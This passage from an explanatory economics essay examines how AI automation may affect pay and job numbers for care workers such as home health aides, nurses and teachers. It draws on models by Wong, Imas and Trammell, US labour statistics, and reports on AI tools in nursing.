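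The cost of having AI do a task limits what people can earn by doing it. That limit is probably already low for typed counselling, because chatbots have done well in trials. It is much higher for bathing someone with dementia, because replacing the aide would take a safe, dexterous robot rather than a chatbot subscription. For now, aides' wages are low for reasons that have little to do with the cost of AI.

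### The case for rising pay

Wong reaches a more hopeful conclusion. His model separates knowledge that AI can learn from text and other records from "first-personal" skill, which people acquire by living through situations. A nurse uses first-personal skill when she notices that a patient who claims to be fine is not. Wong assumes that AI has none of this skill and never will. In tasks where knowledge can't replace it, AI therefore produces nothing useful, however cheap computing becomes.

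As AI makes everything else cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on these human-only tasks, while the supply of human attention stays limited. In Wong's main scenario, real pay for first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its level before AI, and pay for ordinary cognitive skill to about 3.3 times. In the worked example, s would then climb towards 100 percent, which would easily outweigh the crowding of workers into care.

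The size of the increase is very uncertain. It ranges from 2.6 times when 65 percent of tasks are permanently human to 15 times when only 25 percent are, because a smaller human domain makes the skill scarcer. The ranking of the two skills also reverses if the human-only tasks depend mainly on cognitive knowledge, which then earns 36 percent more than first-personal skill.

The weakest assumption in Wong's model is that AI's first-personal skill stays at exactly zero. Wong argues that no training data contains the experience itself, but customers pay for results, and chatbots trained on records of human behaviour have already made people feel understood. The model is more convincing for work that combines touch, observation and trust, especially if families would rather cut other spending than leave an elderly parent unwashed.

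Even a large premium for human attention might not reach today's aides. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect customers to pay more for verified human presence, but mainly in a narrow tier of scarce, high-status work. They point out that women, migrants and people on lower incomes do a disproportionate share of care work and may not receive the premium. For example, a rich family might pay a private companion well while a local agency still offers aides $17 an hour.

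### Why aides earn little today

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is the main payer for long-term care in the United States, according to KFF's *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026). Shortages usually push wages up, but a care agency that depends on Medicaid can't charge more than the state's rate, so a shortage is more likely to leave shifts unfilled than to raise pay. Most of the agency's clients can't add much of their own money either, since they qualified for Medicaid partly by having little.

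The job is also easy to enter. KFF found that 55 percent of direct care workers have no education beyond high school, compared with 31 percent of other workers. New nursing assistants can start work before completing the required training, which they have four months to finish. This makes the job accessible to people who urgently need one, but employers also don't have to raise pay much to replace workers who leave.

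Women make up 85 percent of the workforce, and immigrants 30 percent. The Economic Policy Institute argues that this is no coincidence, and that American society has devalued both the people who need care and the people who provide it. Such devaluation is hard to separate from the effects of schooling, experience and public payers' budgets.

In *Wages of Virtue* (2002), the sociologists Paula England and Michelle Budig and the economist Nancy Folbre followed young Americans over time and compared the same person's pay in caring and other jobs, adjusting for experience, education and many features of the work. They found that caring jobs paid both men and women roughly 5 to 10 percent less, though this affected more women because more women did caring work.

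Barry Hirsch and Julia Manzella found a smaller effect in *Who Cares – and Does It Matter?* (2015). They scored each occupation by how much caring it involved, instead of sorting jobs into caring and not caring. Among people who changed jobs, a sizeable increase in caring (one standard deviation on their scale) lowered pay by only about 2 percent.

Neither estimate comes close to explaining why aides earn 47 percent less than the average worker. Low entry requirements and low public payment rates probably matter more. But a comparison that adjusts for industry can hide some of the devaluation. If legislators set low rates because they think of care as something women do anyway, every employer in the industry will pay less, and the adjustment will remove that effect from the estimate.

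### Whether office workers would move into care

Many office workers would resist moving into care, although the worked example sends every displaced worker there at once. An aide on average pay who worked full-time all year would earn about $36,900, which is 21 percent less than the average customer service representative ($46,590) and 55 percent less than the average human resources specialist ($81,990). The work is also physically demanding, and Ruffini and colleagues note its high injury rates.

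The existing workforce gives some idea of who would stay. PHI (2025) found that men and white workers leave direct care at higher rates than women and workers of colour. This may be partly because they have better job options. If so, the difference would shrink as those options disappeared. People who have lost an office job and used up their savings might accept work they would refuse today.

Workers displaced by technology may not be good at care work. In *Looking for a job?* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece about Singapore, Derek Tan argues that care should not become "a refuge for those displaced by technology". An aide may have to support someone recovering from a fall, coordinate services for an exhausted relative and earn the trust of a lonely client. Tan regards these as skills that people acquire through training and experience. This is a good argument for training newcomers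 properly, but displaced workers may still enter the field while legal entry requirements remain low.

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could push down aides' wages without becoming aides. Many would first look for work in shops, clinics and reception areas, including the medical assistant jobs that aides now move into. If those jobs filled up or paid less, agencies could keep their aides more easily without raising pay. Clients might benefit from the lower turnover, since high turnover among home care workers is associated with more falls and more symptoms of depression among clients.

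### Who would pay for better wages

The most direct remedy is for Medicaid to pay agencies more, on the condition that they spend the money on wages. Raising average pay from $17.73 an hour to $24.51, the median for all American jobs, would cost about $69 billion a year if all 4.9 million workers were full-time, and less in practice. Congress is instead cutting federal Medicaid spending by $911 billion over ten years, or roughly $91 billion a year, according to KFF.

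Automation would make society richer, but it wouldn't necessarily raise enough tax revenue to pay for public services. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled European Union countries, where taxes fund health care and education and fall more heavily on labour than on capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent and shifts income from wages to capital. If governments expand services in line with what households want and leave tax rates unchanged, the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of the economy.

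Almost all of that comes from the weaker tax base, and cost disease adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If governments instead hold services at their current level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percentage points. Growth could pay for today's services, but expanding them as fast as households want would require new revenue, probably from capital. Lee's stipend for carers would have the same funding problem on a larger scale.

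A minimum wage costs the government nothing when the client pays privately. The employer pays at first, then tries to charge clients more or hires fewer people. In the worked example with care at 20 percent of spending, a minimum wage of 1 would leave enough money for only 60 carers, and 40 people would have no work. Fewer people would lose work if clients spent more rather than going without care. Where Medicaid pays, raising the minimum wage without raising the Medicaid rate would increase agencies' costs but not their payments, and some would cut hours or close. The Department of Labor has proposed removing minimum wage and overtime protections from home care workers, which would leave the weakest of them with no federal minimum wage.

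Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, prefers a wage subsidy, in which the government adds money to what an employer pays. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he argues that this would both encourage hiring and raise low wages. A subsidy can work only if some demand for human labour remains. Ozimek expects it will, because people keep paying for human service even after machines can do the same work.

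In the worked example, a subsidy of 0.4 per carer would raise everyone's pay from 0.6 back to 1 without costing any jobs. Funding it would take 40 of the 240 units of goods in taxes, mostly from the owners of the machines. Real employers might respond by cutting their own contribution to pay, especially if they had many applicants, in which case some of the subsidy would go to agencies and their clients. Adding a minimum wage would limit that, but it would have to be low enough for agencies to keep hiring.

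## The relational sector: how many care jobs could there be?

If displaced workers move into care, their pay will depend on the share of income the public spends on care. The economist Alex Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that this share will grow. He forecasts the rise of a "relational sector", which ranges from nursing and teaching to personal cooking and craft brewing. By his count, education, care, hospitality and similar services already provide nearly 50 million US jobs, more than a quarter of the total.

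### From cheap goods to more carers

Imas's argument starts with automation making goods cheaper, which raises real incomes. People don't spend the gain evenly across goods and services. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat at least as much. As food became cheaper, households spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into the industries that supplied them.

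What people spend the money on next depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one percent. Food has an elasticity below one, so its share of spending shrinks as people get richer, while anything with an elasticity above one takes a growing share. Imas expects relational services to have an elasticity above one, and cost disease would increase their share further by making them more expensive relative to goods.

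The worked example with 100 workers shows roughly how high the elasticity must be. At the start, people spend 20 of their 100 units of income on care. Once all 100 workers are carers, they can keep their old wage only if people spend 100 units of a total income of 340 on care. Care spending has to grow fivefold while income grows 3.4-fold, which requires an elasticity of about 1.3.

Much also depends on who has the money. In the example, 240 of the 340 units go to the owners of the machines, so carers' wages depend mainly on what those owners want to buy. In earlier work, Imas himself described how an economy could shrink if owners already had all they wanted and displaced workers had nothing to spend.

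### How richer people spend

Imas takes his historical evidence from the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who modelled the shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They attribute over 75 percent of this shift to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. This is good evidence that rich societies want different things from poor ones, but weaker evidence that they want human company, because services also include banking and phone contracts, which a firm can sell to millions of customers with few staff.

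Household spending is more relevant. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But people need help with washing and dressing because they are old or disabled, and a rich 85-year-old doesn't need more baths than a poor one. Rich families may buy longer visits or a better-trained aide, so care could still have an elasticity above 1.3, but we can't infer that from what they spend on restaurant meals.

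Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. The example is more convincing than a survey because these customers were spending their own money, but some of them may have come back for the seats rather than for the contact with staff.

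### Exclusivity and the value of a human

Imas argues that demand for human work might keep growing because people often want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. Since this desire depends on comparison, getting richer doesn't satisfy it. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of participants wouldn't be able to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off.

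Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints with different descriptions of AI's role in making them. People valued human-made art 44 percent more when it was offered as a single copy instead of many, but valued AI-made art only 21 percent more. Imas concludes that AI makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies exist.

He extends this reasoning to nurses, therapists and childcare workers, but most of what they provide has little to do with exclusivity. A woman who needs help getting into the bath doesn't value that help more because her neighbour has to go without. She may well prefer a gentle person she knows to a machine, but that is a different preference, and the experiments on human and AI-written messages of comfort are better evidence for it. It is also easier to satisfy, because she may not want the aide to stay once she has had her bath and some company.

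Exclusivity probably matters more in education. Parents may hire a tutor partly to put their child ahead of other children, and the advantage disappears when the other parents hire tutors too. This demand could support many teaching jobs, though they would mostly serve families that can afford to compete.

### Trammell's objection

The economist Philip Trammell also thinks that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that their value depends on a human having made or performed them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he uses such goods to explain why machines that outnumber and outperform people would not automatically earn most of the income. But in a comment on Imas's essay, he doubts that people will spend a larger share of their money on these goods as they get richer.

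Trammell argues that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, and they spend "a share of ~0" on performers. He attributes this to inventors, who kept creating new things to buy that didn't need a human. A medieval lord who wanted music at dinner had to hire a musician, while a modern family can choose between recordings, films and video games.

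"Hundreds of times" is probably too high, since Trammell's own illustration implies that an American with $40,000 a year has about 40 times the average income in medieval England. The argument works just as well with 40 times.

If Trammell is right, comparing rich and poor households in 2022 is a bad way to predict spending after AI. The comparison shows what people do with more money when everyone can buy the same products. But AI will also create new products, which Trammell points out are missing from Imas's model.

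Imas already concedes in the essay that labour's share of total income may fall, but argues that the relational sector can remain a substantial part of the economy. This is arithmetically possible, because if wages fell from 60 to 30 percent of national income while the economy grew fivefold, total pay would still be two and a half times as high as before. But if the share fell close to zero, as it has for performers, even very fast growth might not make up for it.

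Imas and Trammell both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services, while technology pushes down labour's overall share of income. Imas takes this as evidence that the relational sector can grow even as labour's share falls, while Trammell concludes that new technology can cancel out the effect of growing wealth. Imas also argues that factory goods displaced craftsmen when most households were short of money, and that richer households may return to human-made things. But Americans are already much richer than their great-grandparents were, and most still wear factory-made shirts.

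Performers may be a poor comparison for carers, because one singer can make a recording for millions of people, while a carer has to bathe each person individually. Health care has also taken a large share of the gains from growth, reaching 18 percent of the American economy in 2024. But new products could reduce the need for carers too. A drug that prevented dementia would spare many families years of paid care, and they would gladly buy it.

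### More musicians, but fewer per person

Adam Ozimek's Economic Innovation Group article is more optimistic about performers. The player piano and the phonograph were already on the market in the 1890s, yet more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Ozimek also notes that restaurant chains began introducing tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters.

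A reader replied that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times. There is now roughly one musician for every 1,700 people, compared with one for every 950 in 1900. Musicians' share of the population fell even though incomes rose enormously, which supports Trammell more than Imas. An occupation can survive a century of automation without creating many jobs for people displaced from other work.

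### What the official projections assume

Care employs far more people than music. In June 2026, private health care and social assistance had 23.9 million jobs, about 15 percent of the non-farm total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the sector to add 2.2 million more between 2025 and 2035, or 37 percent of all new American jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of the new jobs in the economy, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most new jobs* (2025) had put the increase at 739,800 for 2024 to 2034. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics projections vary widely between occupational groups:

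| Occupational group | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support, including aides | +13.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | +8.0% |
| Community and social service | +7.4% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Teaching and library work | +1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

Ageing and chronic illness explain most of the growth in health care, so these figures are weak evidence of whether richer people will choose to buy more human attention. The bureau also expects jobs in the offices of non-physician mental health practitioners to grow by 27.6 percent, even though chatbots have done well in therapy trials.

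The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that technology will advance at its historical pace, and acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so the projections could not show mass unemployment even if AI were about to cause it. They are a useful guide to what an ageing population would need in a fairly normal decade, but AI's progress in 2026 makes a normal decade unlikely.

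Even if the projections are right, the new jobs would replace only a small part of the losses that Kai-Fu Lee expects. If AI eliminated 40 percent of the country's 170 million jobs, 68 million people would need other work. The 2.2 million new jobs in health care and social assistance could employ about 3 percent of them.

### How much more care people could use

Demographic projections leave out a lot of care that people want but don't get. Making American school classes 20 percent smaller would require about 920,000 more teachers, an increase of a quarter. Giving the lowest-achieving quarter of pupils 90 hours of tutoring a year, in groups of three, would take about 400,000 tutors.

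A more ambitious change, cutting classes from 20 pupils to six, would require over 8 million extra teachers. Lee's suggestion of ten times as many teachers would bring the total to about 37 million, with fewer than two pupils per teacher. So the number of care jobs has no obvious physical limit, at least until every child has a private teacher, but it does depend on funding.

Paying 920,000 more teachers the current average elementary school salary would cost about $67 billion a year before pensions and other benefits. Some evidence supports smaller classes. Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes of about 15 or 22. The smaller classes improved achievement and raised college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points, from 26.4 percent. A legislature might decide that these gains justify the expense, or it might prefer AI tutors because they cost less.

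The people who need care most are often the least able to pay for it. Children can't borrow against their future earnings to pay for a better nursery, and many older people have used up their savings by the time they need an aide. If care jobs follow private spending, the rich may get smaller classes and longer doctor's appointments while home care agencies still can't fill their shifts. Most of the possible growth in care jobs therefore depends on public budgets, even if Imas is right about what people want.

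### Whether each person will get fewer hours of care

The number of carers also depends on how many hours of human help each person gets. Robots are unlikely to take over most of an aide's physical work in the next few years. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the leading team in a 2025 robotics competition completed only 12.4 percent of full household tasks, and those were in simulated homes.

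Monitoring is easier to automate. An aide spends part of a visit being there in case the client falls or leaves the bath running, and cameras and motion sensors can do some of this. At workshops in 2024, Green, Ruth and colleagues described an imagined monitoring system to 18 home aides and six nursing assistants (*We Are the Dirty Hands*, 2026). The system would detect signs that an older person might fall, tell them to sit down and alert their carer.

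Many of the aides feared for their jobs. One said that the system would make the work less stressful but could "cut down our hours". Another asked what would disappear if the system succeeded, and answered, "The caregiver!" The nursing assistants worried less about their own jobs, because their patients needed more help and human contact. One aide expected rich clients to keep paying for a human caregiver.

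The group was small and was discussing a system that didn't exist, so we can't estimate from it how many hours agencies would cut. But even a modest cut would matter. Nordqvist reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of aides to grow by 18 percent by 2035. If the number of clients grew that much and each received 15 percent fewer hours, the total amount of work would hardly change.

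Monitoring could also create work. If it made home care cheaper and safer, more people might stay out of nursing homes, and those who now get no help might get a few hours a week. Someone would also have to respond to the alerts. The aides expected that they would have to learn the system, explain it to suspicious clients and take the blame when it went wrong. They would need extra paid time for this, which agencies might not give them.

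Hospitals already use many such tools. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32 percent of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. This could give them more time with patients, as Lee hoped it would for doctors.

Wells and Park (2026) give a much less favorable account in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They describe a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a twelve-hour shift. She spends much of the shift checking AI-written notes and orders for errors. An AI nurse on a screen is supposed to make discharges easier, but it can't handle one patient's accent, and he throws a shoe at it.

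Nurses also told the institute that a scheduling program called Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff, according to Gelonghui's *Some Unionised Nurses Say Hospital AI Tools May Do More Harm Than Good* (2026). Union members may be more critical than other nurses, and human managers also make bad schedules. But the complaints show how a hospital can use AI to operate with fewer nurses without having a machine that can do a nurse's job.

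A few reports describe AI directly replacing care workers. In July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for the layoff of 12 nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). That is a very small number of jobs in nursing, which the government still expects to grow.

Hospitals have a stronger financial reason than home care agencies to save labour, because an hour of a registered nurse's time costs almost three times as much as an aide's. When AI saves a nurse an hour of paperwork, the hospital can let her spend that hour with her current patients or assign her more. If insurers pay a fixed amount per stay, assigning her more patients is more profitable, unless the law sets a minimum number of nurses per patient.
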